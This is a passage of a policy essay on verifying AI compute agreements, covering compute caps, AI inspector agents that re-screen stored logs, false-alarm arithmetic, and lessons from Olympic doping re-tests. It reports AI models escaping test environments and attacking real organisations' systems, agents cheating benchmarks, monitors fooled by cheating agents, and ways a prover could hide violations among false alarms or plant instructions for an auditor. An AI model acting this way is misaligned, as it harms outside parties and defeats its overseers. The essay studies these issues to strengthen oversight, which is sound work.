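Lawmakers could avoid having to establish a workload's purpose by writing rules that do not depend on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the case for regulating computing power instead. Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of electricity and equipment, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and inspectors can in principle count operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

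Such rules also leave officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing applies equally to all leading companies, which makes it hard for a government to single out one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but this would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk.

Technical progress strengthens the argument. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that would let a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced each response. A verifier could then enforce a list of approved models without reading the responses. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's account of its own design, proposes limiting each GPU's network traffic to a level high enough for inference but too low for training a leading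 model. This method requires no analysis of the traffic's content.

The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects will probably mix the two. It would instead require companies to use a minimum share of their computing, rising from perhaps 5% to 25%, for research they publish, including most of the code. A company could still do capabilities research, but it would pay for work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. But companies might keep their best code out of these projects for fear of leaks, which would make the safety research less useful.

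These are good reasons to avoid judging purpose where possible, but some proposed rules still depend on it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers, and auditors would have to check that the models' answers to customers didn't return as training data. Another of its options would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research, so auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. A cap on capabilities computing would also require classifying jobs by purpose. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such a cap to be about as good as a delay on using new models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

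Rules that avoid purpose may miss the danger that policymakers care about, as Baker and colleagues caution about technical rules in general. For example, Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that today's rules apply mainly to training compute, while more and more capability comes from how people run a finished model, such as by letting it reason for longer or act as an agent. Developers can also split or modify jobs to stay under a limit. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, and in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* they are fairly optimistic about catching it.

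The same trade-off appears in a debate about inference-only verification, which would establish that monitored chips run only permitted models and could support an international pause on training. *AI 2040*, a policy plan by the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with it and adding checks on training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it useful but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but would let some training continue.

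A company could also use a permitted model to generate training data throughout the pause, and every output would pass an inference-only check. The AI Futures Project lists this kind of stockpiling among the biggest pitfalls of a pause. Outputs would therefore be worth storing even under a rule that ignores purpose, because inspectors could compare them with new training sets if training resumed.

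Measurable rules are a sensible first check because they settle most cases with little effort. Judging a workload's purpose is worth the extra effort for large jobs where the measured quantity is a poor indicator of danger, as with rollouts and generated data.

### Judging old work by new categories

Suppose the company ran its April tests when the rules counted all tests as safety work. Two years later, regulators decide that tests count as capabilities work if their results guide training. Under the new definition, the old records might show that the company exceeded its cap, even though it followed the rules at the time. Most legal systems do not punish people for acts that were lawful when committed. Companies that feared such punishment would also have a reason to keep fewer records.

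Applying an old definition to new evidence is less troubling, but it can still produce odd results. The company that spends 20% of its computing on capabilities and 51% on customers might also have a 20% cap on capabilities. If in September it trains on a tenth of the answers it wrote for customers in March, about 5 points of the March total would move to capabilities, and the company would have broken its March cap because of something it did in September. Counting those GPU-hours against the September cap would be fairer. It would also discourage stockpiling data, because old data would use up part of the cap whenever the company trained on it.

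Vague definitions cause the hardest disputes. "Any positive capabilities effects" is so broad that a regulator could present almost any new category as a clarification of it. One precaution would be to hash the definition in force and the company's reasons for each classification when the report is made, so that later inspectors could judge the work by the wording that applied at the time.

Dean and Larsen also recommend, as a safeguard, that companies state explicitly that they do not engage in the practices most open to gaming. If a company declared in 2026 that it had not trained on customers' answers, inspectors in 2028 could test that statement without first agreeing on what counts as capabilities research.

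Applying new categories to old compute reports can still make years easier to compare. When accounting standards change, companies often restate earlier results so that investors can follow the trend, and such a restatement is not an admission of fraud. Regulators could likewise accept restated compute reports without treating them as admissions of misreporting.

A treaty would make new categories harder to impose, because both parties in Cankaya's design agree on the format of the findings beforehand. The verifier could not apply a new category to old records on its own. This would protect an honest prover from a verifier looking for pretexts, but a dishonest prover could use it to block a category that would expose it, just as it could refuse to sign new screening software.

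## AI inspectors that read stored records for meaning

The records of one large workload can run to thousands of pages of messages, code and answers. No inspectorate could employ enough people to read millions of workloads a day, and neither party to a treaty would want the other's staff to read its customers' conversations. Inspector agents are meant to solve both problems by using large language models to read ordinary text and answer questions such as whether a batch of messages looks like fraud.

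Internet platforms have screened posts with software for decades, as Cankaya notes, but keyword and pattern matching often fails when the meaning depends on context or when someone is trying to evade detection. A filter that looks for the word "password" would flag a bank's security advice and miss a fraudster who asks for "sign-in details". A language model can interpret the message as a whole, and inspectors can ask it a new question without writing new code, which makes it well suited to re-screening stored records.

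AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a simple version, in which a company gives inspectors read-only access to its internal logs and messages. AI agents search them for possible violations, and people review what the agents find. Under this proposal, the company's own agents could do the reading, which would be convenient but would let a dishonest company control its inspector.

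### Three systems and what they reveal

Hausenloy and Li built an inspector agent that Cankaya cites as earlier work. Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents an AI auditor that answers questions about private files. Anthropic's Clio system, described in *Clio* (2024), summarises how people use the company's Claude models.

| | Hausenloy and Li's inspector agent | Agentic Witnessing | Clio |
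|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Telemetry from a job | Private files, such as program code | Chats between users and Claude |
| What it produces | A verdict, a level of confidence and the signals behind the verdict | One of four answers to each question | Summaries of groups of similar chats |
| What it hides from people outside | Nothing by itself, so the protection depends on where it runs | The files and the reasons for each answer | Individual chats and small groups of chats |

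Hausenloy and Li gave Claude tools and instructions for reading a recording of a chip's power draw, memory use, clock speed, temperature and activity. In their demonstration, Claude judged whether the job was training or inference and how large the model was. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for the demonstration. It also doesn't show that an agent can judge a job's purpose, since Rahman and Tajdari's random forest tries to recognise training too.

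The agent's list of signals is still useful because another program can check it. For example, if the agent lists a sharp drop in power once a second, the program can check whether those drops happened. Under a treaty, the list would have to stay inside the auditing environment unless both parties agreed to release it, because even a short explanation could leak a secret.

### An auditor with four possible answers

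Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds research. His system is meant to answer questions that require understanding the files, such as whether a company's code does what a published paper describes.

The prover first hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes, so the auditor can detect any change to a file during the audit. The auditor is a language model with tools to list, search and read the files. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that uses a key from the chip's manufacturer to prove which program is running. The verifier has its own language model, which breaks a broad question into narrow ones and uses each answer to choose the next.

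The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. The auditor writes its reasons in a separate report and encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. The prover could later decrypt the report for a court.

A hostile verifier could still extract a secret through its questions, for example by asking whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1, then the second. Each reply is one of four possible answers and so carries at most two bits, which means Rowstron's suggested limit of about 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits per session. That protects a 256-bit key in a single session, but four sessions could be enough to reveal it. Inspectors who re-screened the same files for years would therefore need a limit on the total number of questions, and any they used in 2026 would no longer be available for better software in 2029.

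Cankaya thinks the software could work in his own design, where a leak of even a few bits may be serious. He would not rely on trusted execution environments, because rival states are unlikely to trust the companies that make them.

Rowstron tested the auditor on 21 computer science papers with public code, which he treated as private. Each audit covered five questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. The auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Rowstron only emulated the sealed processor. The tests are therefore evidence about the quality of the answers, but not about the system's security.

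The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. Most of the answers were yes. Five were not, and those five seemed correct when a person checked them. Rowstron then repeated the audits, pairing each set of code with a randomly chosen wrong paper. This time, all 42 answers to these two questions were correctly no.

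The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete or well enough written for commercial use. The wrong paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which fits all 105 answers in the test but not these 63. He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline and advises people to read the full verdict instead of relying on one word, but a treaty verifier may receive only that word.

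Deciding whether a set of messages amounts to a covert influence campaign is probably more like rating the quality of code than checking whether code matches a paper. Inspector agents may be more reliable at comparing a record with a specific claim about it. A draft of Rowstron's paper described a limit on the number of questions before he had added that limit to the software, and the auditor reported that it was missing. Checking an operator's label for a job against the stored record is a similar task.

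A prover might also plant instructions in its files to mislead the auditor. Rowstron considers this infeasible to prevent, but the hashes preserve evidence of any attempt for later inspectors to find.

### Summaries of many conversations

In Clio, a language model reads raw chats and writes a short description of what each user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software then groups similar descriptions, discards groups with too few chats or users, and summarises the rest. Finally, a language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group.

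In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats whose topics Anthropic's researchers knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The result shows that Clio can describe common uses, which is easier than finding a disguised one.

Discarding small groups protects people who make unusual requests, but it also hides rare violations. A single request for help with a biological weapon would not appear in the summaries, while 40,000 fraudulent emails would form a group large enough to notice. Clio is therefore better at finding coordinated misuse, and Cankaya says it does catch such misuse. Anthropic deliberately did not connect Clio's output to automated enforcement.

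The privacy protection isn't certain either. *Clio* acknowledged that identifying details could survive if several safeguards failed on the same chat, and Anthropic planned to improve those safeguards by using its latest Claude models. Newer models could also produce better summaries of old chats, but the company would still need the chats themselves, because nobody could recover a discarded group from the summaries alone.

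Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates and stops misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud and biological misuse. These areas overlap closely with the forbidden uses on Cankaya's sample list.

### Finding a copying campaign across thousands of accounts

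Unlike a treaty inspector, a company that searches its own logs can read everything it has kept, compare accounts freely and act on a suspicion without convincing a rival government. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported one result of such a search, accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which companies often do legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

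According to Anthropic, the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce.

A check that judged each prompt separately could easily have missed the copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt any business might send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic found such patterns with classifiers and with software that compares how accounts behave.

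The text showed what the accounts were trying to obtain, but Anthropic needed other evidence to work out who was behind them. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and details of the computers that sent the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. The metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also got some evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity on their own services. An archive of only prompts and answers would not have included most of this evidence.

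Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product plans, using evidence outside the log to help establish what the requests were for.

Anthropic made the accusation in a post that contains no logs outsiders could check. The company also uses the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

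### Searching 481 million old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic looked for violations by its own models in transcripts of past cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks simulated computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

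The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for its first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026.

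The evidence had been in storage for about seven months. A better reader would still have missed it in July because nobody had given the reader those transcripts. Anthropic found the gap because it had to assemble its records for an outsider. Inspectors therefore need a complete list of existing records for re-screening, which Cankaya's taps are meant to provide.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A simple scan selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

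The clean result is reassuring, but it depends on the simple scan, because Claude read only the transcripts in which the scan found signs of internet access. Finding the four known incidents is also a weak test, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search.

Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, which is another reason for outside checks. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

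### Cheating on benchmarks

AI-assisted reading has also exposed cheating on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Automatic scoring typically judges only the result, so it can miss how the agent reached it.

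An AI reader can also miss cheating that is in plain view. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, which describes a tool for examining agents' logs, reports that language models acting as monitors were surprisingly easy to persuade. They often accepted a sophisticated justification from an agent that had cheated. The paper suggests that this may happen because companies train agents and monitors in similar ways.

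The tool Hodoscope plots the actions of several models on a map and highlights the areas where one model's actions are more common than the others'. A person then reviews the actions in those areas. Inspectors could use this method on old records without first defining the violation they are looking for, although any difference they find may be harmless.

### When there is less reasoning to read

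Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps can show what a model was trying to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents partly to weak security procedures and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is much easier to recognise if the model has written its reasoning down.

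The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and reviewed the other eight. People can read a few transcripts this closely, but the method depends on the transcripts containing enough information to explain the model's actions.

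In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The stored log of such a job may contain only the request, the actions and the result. A better inspector agent in 2029 could interpret these more skilfully, but it would still lack any reasoning the model did not write down.

Replaying the job would reproduce the model's internal calculations, which future tools might be able to interpret. The parties would need to keep the model's weights as well as its text. An agreement could also adopt Cankaya's first sample rule, which would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what the models are doing, and to avoid designs that reason in a form people cannot read.

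### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good inspector agent will wrongly flag some permitted workloads. Suppose one with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% reads 3,000 records, three of which contain violations.

- On average, it flags 2.7 of the three violations (3 × 0.9).
- It also flags about 30 of the 2,997 honest records (2,997 × 0.01).

The agent makes the right decision about 99% of the time, but only about one in twelve of its flags is correct because so few records contain violations. If 300 of the 3,000 records contained violations, the same agent would correctly flag 270 of them and wrongly flag only 27 others.

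A 1% false alarm rate may be optimistic for judgements about purpose, given how often Rowstron's auditor changed its answers about code quality. At 10%, the agent would flag about 300 honest records. False alarms also increase with the number of records. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed for Anthropic, people would have had to examine about 92,000 false alarms.

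Re-screening flags more honest records, as it does for detectors that read GPU measurements. At a 1% false-positive rate per screening, if inspectors screened the same archive ten times and the mistakes were independent, the chance of flagging an honest record at least once would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, which is about 290 of the 2,997 honest records.

### Hiding among the false alarms

Two commenters on Cankaya's draft thought false alarms could defeat the system. They expected inspector agents to raise so many that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to disregard them. One pointed out that the covert-adversary argument, in which a single detection is enough to expose a cheat, works only if a flag means cheating. A cheater could keep its violations within the usual number of false alarms without having to avoid the inspectors' samples, and the verifier would gradually learn to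 dismiss the flags.

The illustration above can show how much cheating might go unnoticed. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 records every day. An honest prover would average 30 flags a day and exceed 40 by chance on about 3% of days, so the parties might agree to treat up to 40 flags as normal. A cheater with ten violations in each day's sample would average 39 flags and stay within the limit on about 60% of days. Ten violations in 3,000 records is 0.33%, which would be about 57 million of the 17 billion daily requests at Cankaya's example site.

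The verifier could detect this by adding up the flags over a longer period. Over 30 days, an honest prover would average 900 flags, with most months between about 840 and 960, while the cheater would average almost 1,170. But an honest prover might have the same total if new customers wrote unusual prompts that raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%. A total that high would therefore justify a closer look but wouldn't prove cheating.

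The commenter also argued that the false alarm rate comes from the detector, so it limits what any investigation can establish, whoever runs it. This is true when the investigation has no other evidence. The following table uses the same illustrative figures to show what happens if every flagged record goes to a second checker that also has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Stage | Honest records flagged | Violations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
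|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 30 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Second check with independent mistakes | 0.3 | 2.4 | 89% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 15 | 2.4 | 14% |

The second checker is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another language model with similar training may make the same ones, as the experience of Hodoscope's developers suggests. Replay can rule out a corrupted record, but it can't show what the job was for. Better evidence of purpose would come from outside the text, for example from the account and payment details that Anthropic used, or from a later training set that contains the model's answers.

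Collecting such evidence exposes more of the prover's secrets. An honest prover would resist opening its customers' files over 30 harmless records a day. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on levels of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. He does not specify the levels, but they might work as follows:

1. The verifier learns only the hashes of the flagged record.
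2. A different inspector agent examines related records, such as others from the same account, inside the auditing environment.
3. The prover explains the record and supplies supporting evidence.
4. A small joint team reads the text and decides.

If the second level worked as well as the independent check in the table, about three records a day would reach the third level, compared with 33 if every flagged record did.

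Cankaya also wants the system tested before use, so that both sides know which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous technical evidence.

The parties would need to fix the thresholds for each level before seeing any results. Otherwise the verifier could lower a threshold to embarrass a rival, and the prover could call for a higher one whenever it got into trouble. Alimoğlu found that a threshold calculated after the prover commits to an answer catches more cheating. The parties could still use this approach by agreeing on the method of calculation in advance and applying it later.

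Fixed thresholds would still let some cheating through, since a prover that knew them could plan around them. Re-screening makes that plan riskier. A violation hidden among false alarms has already been flagged, so inspectors would have far fewer records to search than if it had never been flagged. At 33 flags a day, a year of checks would produce about 12,000 flagged records, and newer software could re-examine all of them. For this to work, the prover would have to keep the data behind dismissed flags, and the agreement would have to let inspectors reopen cases that both parties had closed.

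## Stored athletes' samples: re-testing with newer methods

After the 2008 Beijing Olympics, laboratories reported about ten urine samples that looked suspicious but did not meet the strict criteria for a positive test. World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) rules count such results as negative. But the International Olympic Committee (IOC) still had the samples, and its medical director said it would probably test them again, according to *Une dizaine de résultats suspects à Pékin* (2008).

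Anti-doping is the closest existing practice to retroactive compliance screening. Officials seal athletes' samples, store them for years, and retest some when chemists have better methods. They publish the results, which give some idea of how much inspectors can gain by waiting.

### Two bottles and a time limit

An athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B, which the athlete seals. The laboratory opens only the A bottle for the first test. If a test finds a banned substance, even ten years later, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B bottle. The case goes ahead if the athlete does not ask for this analysis or if it confirms the finding, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026), an independent body that runs the Olympic anti-doping programme for the IOC.

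The second bottle, known as the B sample, is a useful safeguard. In 2016, B samples failed to confirm two positive re-tests from Beijing, according to FloTrack's *IOC: 45 More Positive Cases in Retests*. The B sample protects best against mix-ups and contamination. If the new method were faulty, both bottles would probably produce the same wrong result, much as two similar inspector agents might make the same mistake.

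The World Anti-Doping Code, WADA's rulebook, originally allowed samples to be re-tested for eight years and now allows ten. ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) says the longer limit covers samples collected from 2015 onwards, while IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* dates the change to after the 2016 Rio Games. Rio samples could be re-tested for ten years in either case.

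The IOC has stored samples since the 2004 Athens Games. At first it chose which ones to re-test, but it has since handed that choice to the ITA to make the system more independent. The ITA selects samples by risk, considering the sport, the country, the sample's condition and anything investigators have learned. The IOC has kept the exact testing plan secret because publishing it would help cheats. For the Rio samples, ITA (2023) decided to begin with athletes who were still competing, to finish testing them before the 2024 Paris Games. AI inspectors could similarly start with the records of models that people still use.

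Samples taken at the Games can miss steroid use, since athletes take steroids mainly to build muscle during the months of training beforehand. With up to $5 million from the IOC, ITA has therefore built a central store that also holds samples from the months before each Games (ITA, 2022). An AI archive would have a similar gap if it recorded how people used a model but not how the developer trained it.

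### What re-testing found in Beijing and London samples

In the table below, the numbers of tests and the Beijing re-testing figures come from IOC (2017). The figures for violations found during the Games come from IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020), and the London re-testing figures come from ITA.

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
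| Violations found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Samples tested again | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by re-testing | 65 | 73 |
| Violations per 100 samples tested again | 6.2 | 2.7 |

The original tests found only about a tenth of the violations now known (7 of 72 for Beijing and 9 of 82 for London). The true share was probably lower, because the IOC and ITA did not re-test every sample and the newer methods must miss some doping too. These figures count only cases in which the IOC itself imposed the penalty.

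More than 40 of the 65 Beijing cases involved medallists. Oswald (2017), in *Report of the IOC Disciplinary Commission in charge of the retests*, counted 75 medals withdrawn from the Beijing and London Games by mid-2017. The final number of medals withdrawn from London was 31. Weightlifting and athletics produced 64 of the 73 London violations, and Russia and Belarus had the most cases.

These rates are a poor guide to doping among athletes in general because ITA and the IOC deliberately chose risky samples. They evidently started with the samples most likely to be positive. In an early London round, 23 of 265 samples (8.7%) were positive, compared with about 1% in ordinary testing, according to Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2018). The rate for the whole London programme was less than a third of the rate in that early round. In Australia, officials re-tested 100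 stored samples before the Tokyo Games and found no positives, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples*. By the sampling formula used for AI records, a clean result from 100 random samples would be compatible with a violation rate of nearly 3%, even if the test never missed a violation.

### Breakdown products that last longer

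The first Beijing re-tests, in 2009, led to five sanctions. The IOC had announced that it would look in particular for CERA, a new version of the drug EPO, which increases the number of red blood cells. Most of the later cases involved anabolic steroids, which build muscle.

An athlete who took steroids in training could stop some weeks before a competition and expect a clean test. The body breaks a steroid down into several substances, called metabolites, which leave in the urine at different speeds. In 2008, laboratories tested for the metabolites they knew about, many of which disappeared fairly quickly. Chemists later identified others that remain in the urine for much longer, in tiny amounts, and instruments became sensitive enough to detect them. The ITA attributes most of the London violations to this "long-term metabolite" test, which did not exist in that form when laboratories first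 analysed the samples.

The stored samples had contained the molecules all along. The athletes had prepared for the tests of their day and could not go back and remove a substance whose importance nobody had recognised. Similarly, Gargiulo and Kulp found a brief dip in current in recordings that their first detector had not flagged.

One of them was a Belarusian hammer thrower whose samples from both Beijing and London contained banned steroids. In its decision on her case, IOC (2016) concluded that she had apparently doped regularly throughout her career, and that only the newer metabolite tests had detected the steroids.

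Re-tests also found drugs other than steroids. According to the IOC, a Chinese weightlifter lost a Beijing gold medal when a re-test found GHRP-2, a drug that prompts the body to release growth hormone.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025), a simulation study that also reviews earlier research, cites a count of 134 violations that changed medal results at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Re-analysis of stored samples uncovered 57% of them.

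### Smaller gains from the Rio samples

Re-testing has found far fewer positives from Rio than from London. In January 2026, when the programme was close to its end, ITA reported positive results for seven more athletes, bringing the total to ten. In March, ITA (2026) reported another, from a weightlifter. The announcements do not include the number of samples ITA re-tested, so the rate cannot be compared with London's.

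A likely reason for the small number is that the Rio laboratory already had the steroid test that detected most of the London cases. The first test was therefore much better in 2016, and some athletes may have changed what they took. The ITA credits most of the January positives to new methods and greater sensitivity to newly discovered metabolites. Four of those seven results were for the steroid danabol, two for turinabol and one for ostarine, according to Ghanaian Times' *Athletes fail re-tests from Rio 2016*.

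The ten-year limit for the last Rio samples ran out in August 2026, but cases already open can continue. On 18 September, the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified a Belarusian wrestler who had finished 15th, as the International Testing Agency reported in October.

The difference between London and Rio suggests that AI inspectors should not expect re-screening to find violations at a steady rate. They might find many after somebody discovers a new kind of trace, but very few when the software has only become slightly more accurate.

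### Does the threat of a later test deter?

Re-testing stored samples sometimes catches athletes years later, but that doesn't show that the risk of being caught later deters others from doping. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many athletes dope and how that number changes when testers store samples for longer or store more of them. They have no reliable figures for either. Most estimates put the share of athletes who dope between 5% and 18%, while only about 1% of tests are positive.

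The Olympic record gives some reason to doubt that the threat of re-testing deters doping. The IOC punished five athletes, including a gold medallist, after its 2009 re-tests of Beijing samples. Athletes preparing for London therefore knew that a clean result might not be final, but at least 73 of them doped anyway. Eight athletes appear on the IOC's re-testing lists for both Games. We can't tell from these numbers how many others the threat deterred.

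*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025) tries to fill the gap by simulating athletes. In the simulation, 40% of athletes weigh the costs and benefits of doping, 30% follow the people around them, 20% never dope on principle, and 10% may dope by mistake. The first test catches 20% of the doped athletes it examines, and re-tests become more accurate with time. Over 20,000 runs, the researchers varied the number of samples stored from two to ten per competition and the storage time from two to eight periods of about a year each.

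Doping fell as storage increased, but not by much. The paper's fitted equation is:

share of athletes who dope (%) = 44.78 − 0.38√(samples re-tested) − 0.62√(periods stored)

Going from the least storage to the most lowers the share only from 43.4% to 41.8%. The corresponding equation for detection gives a rise from about 0.4% to 2.2% of athletes. Re-testing more samples raised detection more than longer storage did, but longer storage reduced doping more.

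Even this small deterrent effect depends on the model's assumptions, including that tests keep improving and that many athletes respond to the risk. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, partly because the paper's results do not fit together well. In its baseline simulation, which represents current practice, 26% of athletes dope, but its equation gives about 43% for the same amount of storage.

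*The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement* (Goetsch and Salzmann, 2018) uses game theory to show how delaying re-tests can weaken deterrence. In its model, an agency announces when it will re-test samples and how likely it is to do so, and an athlete then decides how heavily to dope. A later re-test is more likely to detect doping, but the athlete collects more prize money in the meantime. Storage reduces doping in the model, and some combination of storage and re-testing reduces it most. Above a certain budget, however, extra money can strengthen the incentive to dope, because the agency spends it on waiting longer.

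In a survey cited in the simulation paper, 146 elite athletes rated storage and re-testing as only moderately effective. Research on ordinary testing is also mixed. In *Testing the Testers*, Baudouin and Szymanski used Olympic results to infer how athletes respond to more frequent tests. They found signs of deterrence in some sports, such as athletics and wrestling, but not in others where people believe doping is more common.

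There is good evidence that re-testing catches athletes who doped, but only thin evidence that it deters doping. Cankaya's condition, that the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain, depends on what a prover believes about future software, and there is no measurement of a comparable belief in sport.

### Penalties that arrive late

The IOC can take back a medal, but it reassigns medals case by case and only after the disqualified athlete has used up every appeal. After the London re-tests, it withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. It reallocated more than it withdrew because removing a winner can move several other athletes up.

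A reallocated medal is only partial compensation. Athletes in the survey stressed that nobody can fully restore a missed medal ceremony or the publicity that follows a victory. The Australian sprinter Ella Nelson missed the 200-metre final in Rio, her only Olympic event, by one place, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests*. One of the women who qualified ahead of her tested positive almost ten years later, when the ITA re-analysed that woman's sample.

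The penalty may also reach the cheat too late. The IOC's London list includes a silver medallist who died before the IOC announced its decision. ITA reported that in a case involving four Russian rowers and samples from 2014, formal proceedings began in April 2021 and the court ruled in April 2026. Three of the rowers received bans of two years and three months, but the court counted these from 2021, so they had ended in July 2023. The fourth lost his results from that period but received no ban.

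Legal proceedings took up five of the twelve years between the rowers' violations and the ruling. Faster detection would not have shortened the proceedings, so an AI agreement would need a quick way to decide cases as well as a good way to find violations.

### Tampering with the evidence at Sochi

At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, Russian officials tampered with athletes' stored urine samples. Athletes in the scheme had provided clean urine months earlier, which officials froze. At night, laboratory staff passed sealed sample bottles through a hole in the wall to a room used by the security service, whose officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. The conspirators poured out the urine, replaced it with the athlete's clean urine, and added salt or water to match the original measurements. The bottles then went back to the laboratory for testing.

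No future steroid test could have found the doping, because the urine containing the evidence was gone. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Russia's anti-doping laboratory, revealed the scheme in 2016. He had also helped discover a long-lasting metabolite of turinabol, so the evaders had advice from someone who understood the next generation of tests.

Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and had experts examine the stored bottles. They found scratches inside the caps, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce. Tests also showed male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players. The conspirators had removed the steroids but left traces they had not expected anyone to look for.

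Proving that particular athletes took part was harder. In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes whom the IOC had punished, because it found too little evidence against each of them. The IOC's 2020 list contains 12 Sochi cases, all Russian.

AI inspectors could likewise keep more than the data their current software needs. Seals, maintenance records and readings from separate power meters might seem unimportant, but they could later reveal that someone had replaced a log. Even after proving that a data centre's records were false, inspectors could have the same difficulty proving who was responsible.

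### Two copies of the Moscow database

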